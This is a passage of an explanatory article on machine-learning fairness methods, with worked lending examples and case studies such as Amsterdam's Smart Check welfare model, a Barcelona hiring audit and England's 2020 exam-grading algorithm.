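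In an artificial example from the paper, each person belongs to group 0 or group 1 and has one other feature, u, which tends to be higher in group 1. Ordinary training produced the model 0.7 × u + 0.7 × group. Adversarial training produced roughly 0.6 × u − 0.6 × group + 0.6. The corrected model still uses group membership. Its negative weight on group counts membership of group 1 against a person, which cancels the information about group that u carries and so lets the model meet the output standard.

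On the census income data, Zhang and colleagues brought the error rates for men and women to within about 1% of each other with little loss of accuracy. Their proof that the method works assumes that both models converge during training, which they acknowledge is difficult to achieve in practice. The proof also requires mathematical conditions that most neural networks don't meet.

### After training: separate thresholds

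The third family of methods leaves the model unchanged. Hardt and colleagues take the scores from any trained model and choose a separate threshold for each group.

In the lending example, suppose the bank lowers the threshold for group B until it approves 347 of B's 400 repayers. The true positive rate for B rises from 70% to 87%, the same as for A, so the bank now satisfies equal opportunity. The bank also approves more of B's 600 defaulters, 132 instead of 60. Of the 139 additional loans, 67 will be repaid and 72 will not, so the bank loses money on them unless a good loan earns more than a default costs. Among B's approved applicants, 72% now repay, down from 82%. The figure for A is still 87%, so the gap in predictive parity has grown from about 4 points to 14.

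Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well, and these are now 20% for A and 22% for B. Moving the thresholds again generally won't fix this, because each threshold sets both rates, and lowering it never reduces either. If the scores separate repayers from defaulters better in group A, then A's threshold can match B's true positive rate or B's false positive rate, but not both.

Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions. The bank can keep the model's decision for a random 97% of group A, approve another 2.6% and reject the remaining 0.4%. A's true positive rate stays at 0.97 × 86.7% + 2.6% = 86.7%. Its false positive rate becomes 0.97 × 20% + 2.6% = 22%, which matches B's.

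| | Original model | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's repayers approved | 520 of 600 (87%) | 520 (87%) | 520 (87%) |
| A's defaulters approved | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 88 (22%) |
| B's repayers approved | 280 of 400 (70%) | 347 (87%) | 347 (87%) |
| B's defaulters approved | 60 of 600 (10%) | 132 (22%) | 132 (22%) |

The final step makes the two groups' figures match only by making the bank's decisions about group A slightly worse. It adds eight bad loans in group A and does nothing for group B. The number of creditworthy applicants approved in A stays at 520, but on average about two who would have been approved are rejected by chance, and two others are approved instead.

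Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost to a lender using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, from people in four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender profits from anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. It would maximize profit by setting each group's threshold at the score where that chance is 82%. The table shows how much of this maximum profit it would keep under other rules.

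| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, a single threshold made it much harder for Black people to qualify than for white or Asian people. Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because the lender has to judge everyone as poorly as it judges the group whose scores are least informative. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the lender now pays for its own poor predictions, and so has a reason to collect better information about the groups it understands least.

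Separate thresholds require the bank to know each applicant's group and treat people with the same score differently because of it, which may be illegal. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) describes a version for cases where the group is unknown. A second model estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each group, and the software weights each group's adjustment by that probability, so errors in the estimates make the correction less reliable. Suppose the adjustments are again an extra cost of 0.2 for approving someone from A and a rebate of 0.2 for B. An applicant with a 90% chance of belonging to B gets a rebate of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the bank would normally approve anyone more likely than not to repay, her threshold falls from 50% to 42%.

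### What each method requires

Engineers may have little choice between the families of methods. A bank that buys its scores from another company usually can't retrain the model, and a bank that doesn't record its applicants' race can't apply a different threshold to each race.

| Method | Group labels for past cases | Group of each new applicant | Access to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Needed | Not needed | Training data |
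| Feature repair | Needed | Needed, to repair the applicant's features | Training data |
| Constrained optimisation | Needed | Not needed | Repeated retraining |
| Adversarial debiasing | Needed | Not needed | Full control of training |
| Group thresholds | Needed | Needed, or an estimate | None, only the scores |

Every method needs group labels for past cases, so a company that avoids collecting them can't use any of these corrections. Setting thresholds for equal opportunity or equalised odds also requires recorded outcomes, as does measuring those gaps.

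### Which method works best?

Researchers long assumed that group thresholds were too simple to be the best option, and hundreds of papers claimed to improve on them. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested this assumption by training about 11,000 models for 11 tasks, such as predicting people's income, employment and commuting time. The tasks used six datasets, mostly from the US census. Hardt had a stake in the result because he had helped invent the threshold method, but he and Cruz released their code and the results for every model.

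They argued that earlier comparisons had two flaws. First, many competing methods only reduced the gap in error rates, while researchers usually made the threshold method remove it completely, which reduces accuracy more. Second, the competing methods often started from different models, so a good result might have come from a better model rather than a better correction.

Cruz and Hardt addressed the second flaw with a step they call "unprocessing". For each trained model, including those trained to be fair, they chose the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This showed how good the underlying scores were. They then picked the model with the most accurate scores for each task and adjusted its thresholds to allow gaps of various sizes between groups' error rates.

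At every size of gap, this one model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. On three of the five main census tasks, the best scores came from a model trained with a pre- or in-processing method. Such methods can evidently improve a model's scores, possibly because some use far more computing. For example, the constrained optimisation of Agarwal and colleagues took about ten times as long as ordinary training. Even on those three tasks, applying different thresholds to the same scores could produce every worthwhile balance of accuracy and equality.

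Hardt and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason in 2016 why post-processing can work well. If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates, thresholds based on them lead to decisions close to the best possible fair ones. Modern methods probably produce such scores on census tables. Other researchers have constructed cases where post-processing does worse because the available models are too limited to give good scores. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, where scores may be further from ideal.

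They also found that tolerating a small gap in error rates can remove the need for random decisions. In the lending example, the thresholds for equal opportunity give false positive rates of 20% and 22%. A bank that accepted this 2-point gap could use those thresholds without random decisions and avoid the eight extra bad loans.

In *Where to Intervene?*, a second comparison from July 2026, Angelozzi and Arcolezi reached a similar conclusion under harder conditions. They trained models on artificial records that imitate real ones, with random noise added to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. They used four datasets, three types of model and 12 levels of privacy, and repeated each experiment 20 times. They scored each method by its distance from an ideal model with perfect predictions and no gap between groups. Post-processing came closer to the ideal than pre-processing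 in 72.8% of the comparisons, and closer than in-processing in 79.2%.

The average advantage was small, at 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to about 1. The researchers also used the better of two post-processing methods in each case, after leaving out a third, less reliable one. One was a version of the method of Hardt and colleagues, and the other reverses decisions close to the threshold when this would help the disadvantaged group. The researchers had tuned both on real records, while the competing methods learned only from the artificial ones. But post-processing still did best when they repeated the test with private records.

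The results largely fit the way the methods work. Reweighing balances the base rates in the data, and it reduced gaps in approval rates more than gaps in true positive rates. Constrained optimisation preserved accuracy but narrowed the gaps only moderately. Feature repair had almost no effect, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute to the uniform way they prepared the data. Across all the methods, the gaps in approval and true positive rates usually shrank, but the difference in overall accuracy between groups grew by an average of 2 points.

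Thresholds don't help every model, even though they win such comparisons. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the threshold tool from Fairlearn, a free software kit, to models for criminal justice, lending, education, health care and other fields. The main measure was the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of approval, or of whatever else the model predicts. The tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 5.

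All five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla changed the test procedure. Four of them involved tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single changed prediction could move a group's rate from 0% to 100%. The census data had similarly small groups. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, the gap shrank in all four cases. For one census model, the gap had appeared to grow from 30 points to 37, but it fell from 30 to 8 once the small groups were excluded.

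The fifth failure involved a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, used to predict students' results. The tool widened the gap between the sexes from 24 points to 36 because it chose the thresholds using the records that the forest had trained on. The forest had practically memorised those records, so its scores for them were a poor guide to its scores for new students. When Narla chose the thresholds using records that the forest had not trained on, the gap fell to less than 1 point. Using separate records isn't always better, since it produced smaller improvements for the other two types of model.

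The evidence that thresholds harm models that are already nearly fair is weaker. It comes from four cases in two lending datasets. The largest increase, from 0.9 points to 3.1, was in a gap between types of business rather than groups of people.

A clearer example of how a good figure can mislead comes from one of these datasets, the records of Lending Club, an American online lender. A model trained on them predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, almost equal. But the share of borrowers marked as likely to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, including the poorest, although only 20% of the loans in the data had gone bad. Some of this increase came from the tool's different goal of recognising defaulters and repayers equally well, but Narla did not measure how much.

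## Does equalising outputs leave people better off?

If a lender had refused everyone the corrected Lending Club model marked as likely to default, it would have treated the income groups almost equally but turned away about ten times as many people as before the correction. Equalising outputs can leave people worse off even when the records of who defaulted are accurate.

### Worse service for one group

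In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) describe the harm of "levelling down", which is closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other group. They imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer so that doctors can monitor them. The system misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients.

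Suppose 100 white patients and 100 Black patients will develop cancer, and the system flags 90 of the white patients and 70 of the Black patients. The engineers lower the threshold for Black patients until the system flags 80 of them. More healthy people now have unnecessary scans, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. If lowering the threshold further would cause too many false alarms, the engineers can still close the gap by raising the threshold for white patients until the system flags only 80 of them. This second change makes the true positive rates match, but the system misses ten more cancers and no Black patient benefits.

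This can happen because equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates but sets no level for them. Rates of 90% in both groups pass, and so do rates of 0%. In practice, engineers usually pick the most accurate model that passes, which tends to put the shared rate between the two groups' original rates. If a patient has a 48% chance of cancer, changing her label from low risk to high risk reduces the chance that the label is right from 52% to 48%. If she has a 20% chance, the same change reduces it from 80% to 20%. Raising the lower group's rate to 90% would mean relabelling many people like the second patient. Relabelling borderline people in both groups, from low to high risk in one and from high to low in the other, reduces accuracy less.

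Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two introductory examples from free software kits, one applying constrained optimisation to census incomes and the other applying reweighing to credit records. In both, the gap shrank partly because the better-off group's figures fell. These results confirm that gaps can shrink this way, but they don't show that anyone was harmed, since nobody's income or credit depended on the predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image recognition by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering the average true positive rate for every group. Developers can't detect such declines if they report only the size of the gap.

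Lowering one group's figures can help the other group. If a clinic has a fixed number of scans, for example, a scan withheld from one patient can go to another. The objection applies only where one group's loss does not benefit the other, as in the last step towards equalised odds in the lending example.

As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which set a floor that every group must reach. With a floor of 80%, the engineers would still improve the system for Black patients, but they would leave the white patients' rate at 90%. Someone who values equality for its own sake might object to the remaining gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that such arguments can rarely justify levelling down in practice, partly because developers don't measure the harms and benefits that would have to justify it. Choosing the floor is as much a value judgement as choosing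 a fairness measure.

### Testing the wrong people for diabetes

Equal rates can also harm people in both groups at once. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show this in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* with the example of screening for type 2 diabetes. Early diagnosis helps patients manage the disease, but a test has drawbacks, such as time off work. Earlier research suggests that a patient typically benefits from screening if her risk is above 1.5%. The researchers estimated this risk for 18,000 adults in a US health survey, using age, body mass index (BMI), and race or ethnicity. They then compared three screening rules.

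| Rule | Threshold for white patients | Threshold for Asian patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone likely to benefit | 1.5% | 1.5% | Screens 76% of white and 93% of Asian patients |
| Equal screening rates | About 1% | About 2.5% | Screens about 85% of each group |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% | Misses 0.7% of the people with diabetes in each group |

Under the second rule, an Asian patient with a 2% risk misses a test that would probably help her, while a white patient with a 1.2% risk has one that probably isn't worth having. About 8% of Asian patients and 9% of white patients are in these positions. The third rule has much the same effect. With a single threshold of 1.5%, doctors would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with the disease, so equalising the two figures again means testing more low-risk white patients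 and fewer high-risk Asian patients.

A group's screening rate depends on everyone in the group, including people far above or below the threshold, whereas the value of a test to one patient depends on her own risk. If one group contains more high-risk people, making the best decision for each person produces unequal screening rates. Statisticians call this infra-marginality.

The harm therefore occurs when groups differ in their risks and screening does start to help at a risk of 1.5%. A patient who would lose a day's pay by taking the test might need a higher risk to make it worthwhile. If such patients were concentrated in one group, a single threshold would no longer be best for everyone.

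Chohlas-Wood and colleagues favour a single threshold applied to accurate risk estimates, which in this case must account for race. A model that used only age and BMI gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, but the true risk for Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. That model would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit. The researchers acknowledge a good reason to leave race out anyway, which is to avoid encouraging the belief that race is biological destiny.

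This remedy works because the United States could afford to screen every adult. When money is short, some people have to go without. The researchers simulated a city that pays for rides to court, since people who miss a court date can end up in jail. As in Boston, Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $10,000, the city could get 730 more people to court if it gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents, or 710 if it gave them half. The researchers say there is no single correct choice. Giving up 20 court appearances for an equal split might well be reasonable.

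Narayanan adds that such budgets are rarely as fixed as in these exercises, because the money spent on building a model could pay for more help instead. He also points out that people with the same score may not benefit equally. One student may be likely to drop out of college because she is struggling, and another because he plans to run a funded start-up. Academic counselling would help the first much more than the second, so equalising the rate at which two groups receive it could still leave the benefits very unequal.

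### Loans that lower a credit score

Some harms appear only after the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how lending rules affect borrowers' later credit scores. One of them was Moritz Hardt, who had helped introduce equal opportunity two years earlier. They write the change in a group's average score as

Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with credit score x, τ(x) is the share of those people whom the bank approves, and Δ(x) is the average change in score for a borrower who gets a loan. Suppose that repaying adds 50 points and defaulting takes away 100. A borrower can then expect her score to rise only if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

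The table applies these figures to the 1,000 applicants in group B. The first two rows use the approvals from the original lending example and from the correction for equal opportunity. The third shows the outcome if the bank approves 600 people, to match group A's approval rate, and 375 of them repay.

| Rule | Loans repaid | Loans in default | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
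| Original model | 280 | 60 | +8.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 347 | 132 | +4.2 |
| Group A's approval rate | 375 | 225 | −3.8 |

Liu and colleagues call the second result "relative harm", because group B gains less than it would have without the correction. They call the third "active harm", because the group's average score falls.

A bank that maximises profit does no active harm in this model, as long as it needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. This condition is usually realistic because a default costs the bank the money it lent, while repayment earns it only the interest. A fairness rule can lead the bank to lend to people whose chance of repayment is below the borrower's break-even point. The danger is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small and would be worse off if approved at the other group's rate. The bank then loses less money by equalising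 the rates through extra loans in the small group than by approving fewer people in the large one.

Liu and colleagues found that demographic parity can do harm where equal opportunity helps, and vice versa. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank approves a smaller share of that group than of the other group overall, but a larger share of its creditworthy members. The bank then has to lower its approval rate for those creditworthy members to match the other group's.

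The researchers also explain why fairness rules may do better than this suggests. If a bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, it lends the group too little to begin with, so extra loans are more likely to help. Their simple model treats a refusal as having no effect on the applicant, although they show how to change this assumption, and it follows borrowers through only one round of lending. They tested it on real credit scores from 2003 but had to assume how those scores would change. A credit score is also an imperfect measure of how someone is doing, since it would rise for the man who sold his van to repay his loan.

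Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank instead aim directly to raise the disadvantaged group's average score, while limiting the profit it gives up. In the example, the bank would lend to people in group B whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds, or to as many of them as its profit limit allows. This works only if the bank can predict how loans affect its borrowers. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a training method for the same purpose in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*. Users of the method define the long-term harm they want to avoid and choose a tolerance, say 5%. The researchers proved that the chance of the method returning a model that causes this harm is below that tolerance.

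Such guarantees depend on future cases resembling the data. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the mix of people who apply for loans can change with the economy, so a lender has to keep checking whether its model is fair.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of what fairness researchers recommend, and its corrected model still failed when the city used it on real applicants. The model, Smart Check, predicted which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of real errors.

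Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained Smart Check's code and test results and examined them with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The Pulitzer Center published their joint story, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

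The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would face needless investigations at the same rate. This measure divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group, unlike the false positive rate. In one set of test results, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants fared worse by another measure, since 40% of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

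When the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Human caseworkers, by contrast, had more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

The team reweighed the training data to correct for nationality, and the gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighing widened this gap, which the city hadn't checked.

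Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of all applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks this mismatch led the city to set the threshold too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the change in who received them. Chance may also have contributed, given the small number of applications.

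In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year of testing, but he accepted that the city couldn't rule out that the model was discriminating. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

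Ending the project did not end the bias, because the city went back to caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Even if the correction had worked, equal shares of wrong flags would not have shown whether applicants were better off, because a city could meet that standard while needlessly investigating more people in every group. Anke van der Vliet sat on an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project. She told reporters for the Pulitzer Center story that the council's members had wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

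### The people between a score and its effect

People flagged by Smart Check did not automatically lose their benefits. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes three further steps. One employee checked whether the application really needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. Each employee could reduce the harm of a wrong flag or add their own bias.

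The effect of a score depends heavily on the people who use it. Kentucky's bail scores helped white defendants more because of how judges used them. Suppose judges in mostly white rural counties release 80% of the defendants rated low risk, and city judges release 60%. If rural judges hear the cases of 80% of the white defendants with that rating but only 20% of the Black defendants, then 76% of the white defendants and 64% of the Black defendants go free, even though they all have the same rating and no judge treats anyone differently because of race.

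Removing the judges' discretion would close this gap, but Narayanan argues that discretion has a purpose, because no rule can anticipate every case. He is also wary of relying on human review as a safeguard. He has repeatedly seen companies sell tools as fully automated and then, once errors appear, point to fine print that leaves the final decision to a person.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an analyst at the agency turns the requirements into keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue for matching profiles and draws up a shortlist. The employer then chooses from the shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

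Overall, the process looked fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The shortlists looked different.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Paying over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% |

For jobs paying less than €15,000, there was no significant difference. The minimum salary for jobs matched to women was also €1,147 lower on average, and women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. Candidates aged 55 and over were missing from the records, although they made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The process may have excluded them, or someone may just have removed them from the data.

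Galdón-Clavell can't say which stage caused the gaps. The records don't include candidates' skills or experience, the agency doesn't keep the analysts' keywords, and TalentClue doesn't disclose how its matching works. The same candidate can also appear in many pairings, so the results are probably less certain than the sample size suggests. The audit still shows how an equal overall hiring rate can hide differences in the jobs people are considered for.

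### How soon an audit expires

The gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted in Barcelona fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to reduce it. An audit in either year would have been a poor guide to the other. Galdón-Clavell, whose company, Eticas, carries out audits, recommends continuous monitoring.

Organisations that rent a language model have less control, because the provider can change or withdraw it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from several providers decide how much to invest in an imaginary start-up, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the pitch the same. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the first test.

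The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still had the same name and received the same prompts, but its pattern of bias had changed. The average advantage for founders from elite universities had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and an advantage for founders with French names over those with white American names had disappeared. The evidence for a change comes from all nine measured effects together, because no single change was clearly larger than the variation between individual names. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had altered the model or only the way it ran.

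Newer models also favoured founders from elite universities, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's 2025 model mainly gave these founders more money when it invested. Its successor mainly invested in them more often, and the gap in investment rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that most of the bias had gone.

In New York City, an employer can rely on a bias audit of its hiring software for up to a year. Facchini found that model providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring or changing a model, and failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked. Facchini recommends that providers attach a version record to every response, and that a change of model trigger a new audit.

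## Can a model pass output tests and still decide for biased reasons?

Suppose a bank approves every man in group A and every woman in group B, and refuses everyone else. If both groups are half men and half women, the approval rates are as follows.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Group B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The bank considers only an applicant's group and sex, yet it meets demographic parity for both. If creditworthy people are equally common in all four subgroups, it also meets equal opportunity, because it approves half of the creditworthy applicants in each group and of each sex. An auditor who compared A with B, and men with women, would find nothing wrong, even though women in group A and men in group B could never get a loan.

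Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. It can happen by accident. They found similar violations in models trained on real data with standard learning methods.

### Checking more groups

An auditor who compares all four subgroups will catch the bank's rule, but the number of subgroups doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute. Ten attributes define 1,024 subgroups, and 18 define 262,144. A model also cannot treat every conceivable subgroup equally unless it never makes a mistake, because the people it wrongly refuses are themselves a subgroup with an error rate of 100%.

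Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from people's protected attributes, such as women over 60 in group B. For approval rates, they measure the unfairness to a subgroup as

subgroup's share of all applicants × |overall approval rate − subgroup's approval rate|

and require this to stay below a chosen limit for every subgroup. Women in group A are a quarter of the bank's applicants, and their approval rate is 50 points below the overall rate, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants, the same gap gives only 0.005. Weighting by size stops a few chance refusals from counting as bias, but it also lets a bank treat a small minority very badly without exceeding the limit.

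Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is equivalent to learning a simple rule that predicts the bank's decisions from protected attributes alone. The people such a rule marks as likely refusals are a badly treated subgroup. In the worst case, no fast method can be relied on to find such a rule, but ordinary learning algorithms often succeed in practice, and Kearns and colleagues built a training method around them. It alternates between one algorithm that searches for the subgroup with the largest violation and another that adjusts the model to reduce it. The method resembles the constrained optimisation of Agarwal and colleagues, but it doesn't need a short list of groups in advance. On data about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, it roughly equalised false positive rates across the subgroups while still making useful predictions.

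### England's 2020 exam grades

Even this method checks for bias only on the attributes that someone has chosen to protect. In England in 2020, an algorithm passed its equality checks while favouring a group of students that those checks did not cover.

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled A levels, the exams that many English students take at 18 and that universities use to select applicants. The exam regulator, Ofqual, designed a statistical model to replace them, which it describes in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got in each subject, and ranked the students. For most students, the model used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. It took the school's recent results in that subject, adjusted them for how well the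 current students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

In Ofqual's example, 6 of a school's 89 students over three years (6.7%) got an A*, the top grade. If 30 students with similar earlier results took the subject there in 2020, about two would get an A*, even if their teachers thought five deserved one. A student's grade therefore depended on how previous students at the school had done.

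Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual made an exception. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of current students and the number in the past data:

n = 1 / (0.5/current + 0.5/past)

If n was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If n was above 15, the model didn't use those grades. Between 5 and 15, the weight on the teachers' grades fell steadily from 100% to zero. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past students has an n of 12, so the teachers' grades get a weight of 30%. If the teachers had given an A or A* to 60% of the class and the statistical prediction was 40%, the model's target would be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%.

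This exception helped students because most teachers had graded optimistically. Teachers had given an A or A* to 37.7% of entries, whereas the model gave one to 27.6%. It lowered 39% of the teachers' grades and raised about 2%. In Latin, where classes are small, the share of students with an A or A* was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics.

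Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and their results rose most.

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside council control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

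Ofqual, which published these figures, said that such differences also occur in a typical year. But the private schools' gain was unusually large. A year earlier, the changes for all types of school ranged from −1.9 to +0.8 points. The figures can't show how much of the gain came from the small-class exception, because the students also changed between years.

Ofqual tested several models on past results and chose one partly because it treated schools with different mixes of students evenly. After running the model, the regulator compared grades across demographic and socioeconomic groups and concluded in its executive summary that there was "no evidence" that the process had introduced bias. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) adds that the model changed teachers' grades by similar amounts across socioeconomic groups, and that at A and A* it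 changed them more for better-off students.

These findings can all be true, because none of the checks compared students in small classes with students in large ones. The tests on past results were also limited because teachers had not graded earlier students under the 2020 rules. Ofqual therefore had to simulate the exception by assuming that teachers would put 30% of students one grade too high. In the simulation, the exception raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* by about 0.9 percentage points, but the actual share rose by 2.4 points.

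The regulator had also foreseen that small classes might benefit. It considered lowering the grades of larger classes to offset this, but rejected the idea because students in those classes would then have got worse grades than the statistics predicted. This defence is reasonable if grades are valuable in themselves, but weaker if students are competing for limited university places, since a student with an undeserved A can then take a place from someone else.

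According to *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, the process failed to win public confidence and the policy changed in August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's.

### Comparing the reasons for two decisions

Anyone who compared types of school could see the uneven exam results, but biased reasons can also leave results equal in every group. For example, a bank might approve a man mainly because of his income and a similar woman mainly because of her years in the same job, yet approve equal shares of creditworthy men and women overall. Whether this wrongs a woman who gets her loan anyway is a moral and legal question, but detecting it requires a way to compare the reasons.

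Gideon Popoola and John Sheppard, who wrote *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, use feature attributions, which divide a score into contributions from each feature. Their technique, called integrated gradients, starts from a reference person, such as the average man who repaid a loan. It moves in small steps from that person's features to the applicant's and measures how sensitive the score is to each feature along the way. The attribution for feature j is

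(x_j − b_j) × average of ∂f/∂x_j along the path

where x_j is the applicant's value for the feature, b_j is the reference person's value, and f is the model's score. Added together, the attributions equal the difference between the two people's scores.

Suppose a man and a woman both score 0.4 points above the reference person. For him, 0.3 points come from income and 0.1 from years in the job. For her, 0.1 points come from income and 0.3 from years in the job. The researchers treat each person's set of attributions as an arrow, scale both arrows to length 1, and take half the distance between their tips. The result is 0 if the features matter in the same proportions and 1 if the arrows point in opposite directions. In this example it is 0.45.

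They compare each person with someone from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar financial features. If the two get the same decision but different attributions, they count the pair as hidden bias. The table gives some of their results for men and women in the Adult Income data, the census records that Kamiran and Calders also used. The equalised-odds gap is the difference between the groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

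| Method | Equalised-odds gap | Average difference in attributions | Same decision, different reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.124 | 0.478 | 68% |
| Constrained optimisation (Agarwal and colleagues) | 0.048 | 0.600 | 93% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.158 | 0.485 | 67% |
| Feature repair | 0.297 | 0.582 | 91% |
| Group thresholds | 0.351 | 0.602 | 92% |
| Training for consistent attributions | 0.062 | 0.083 | 1% |

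Constrained optimisation provides the clearest evidence that a model's outputs can improve while its reasons become less consistent. It cut the gap in error rates by more than half, but the share of people with the same decision but different reasoning rose from 68% to 93%. Part of that rise is an improvement, because two matched people who had received different decisions for different reasons would enter this category once the correction made their decisions agree, even if the reasons didn't change. But this can't explain why the average difference in attributions also rose.

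The other corrections are less useful for answering this question. Adversarial debiasing, feature repair and group thresholds all left a larger gap in error rates than no correction did, so they didn't produce models that pass an output test. The result for group thresholds is especially odd because that method doesn't change the model's scores. Attributions for those scores should therefore stay the same, yet the average difference rose from 0.478 to 0.602. Some of the differences in the table may come from how the researchers implemented the methods.

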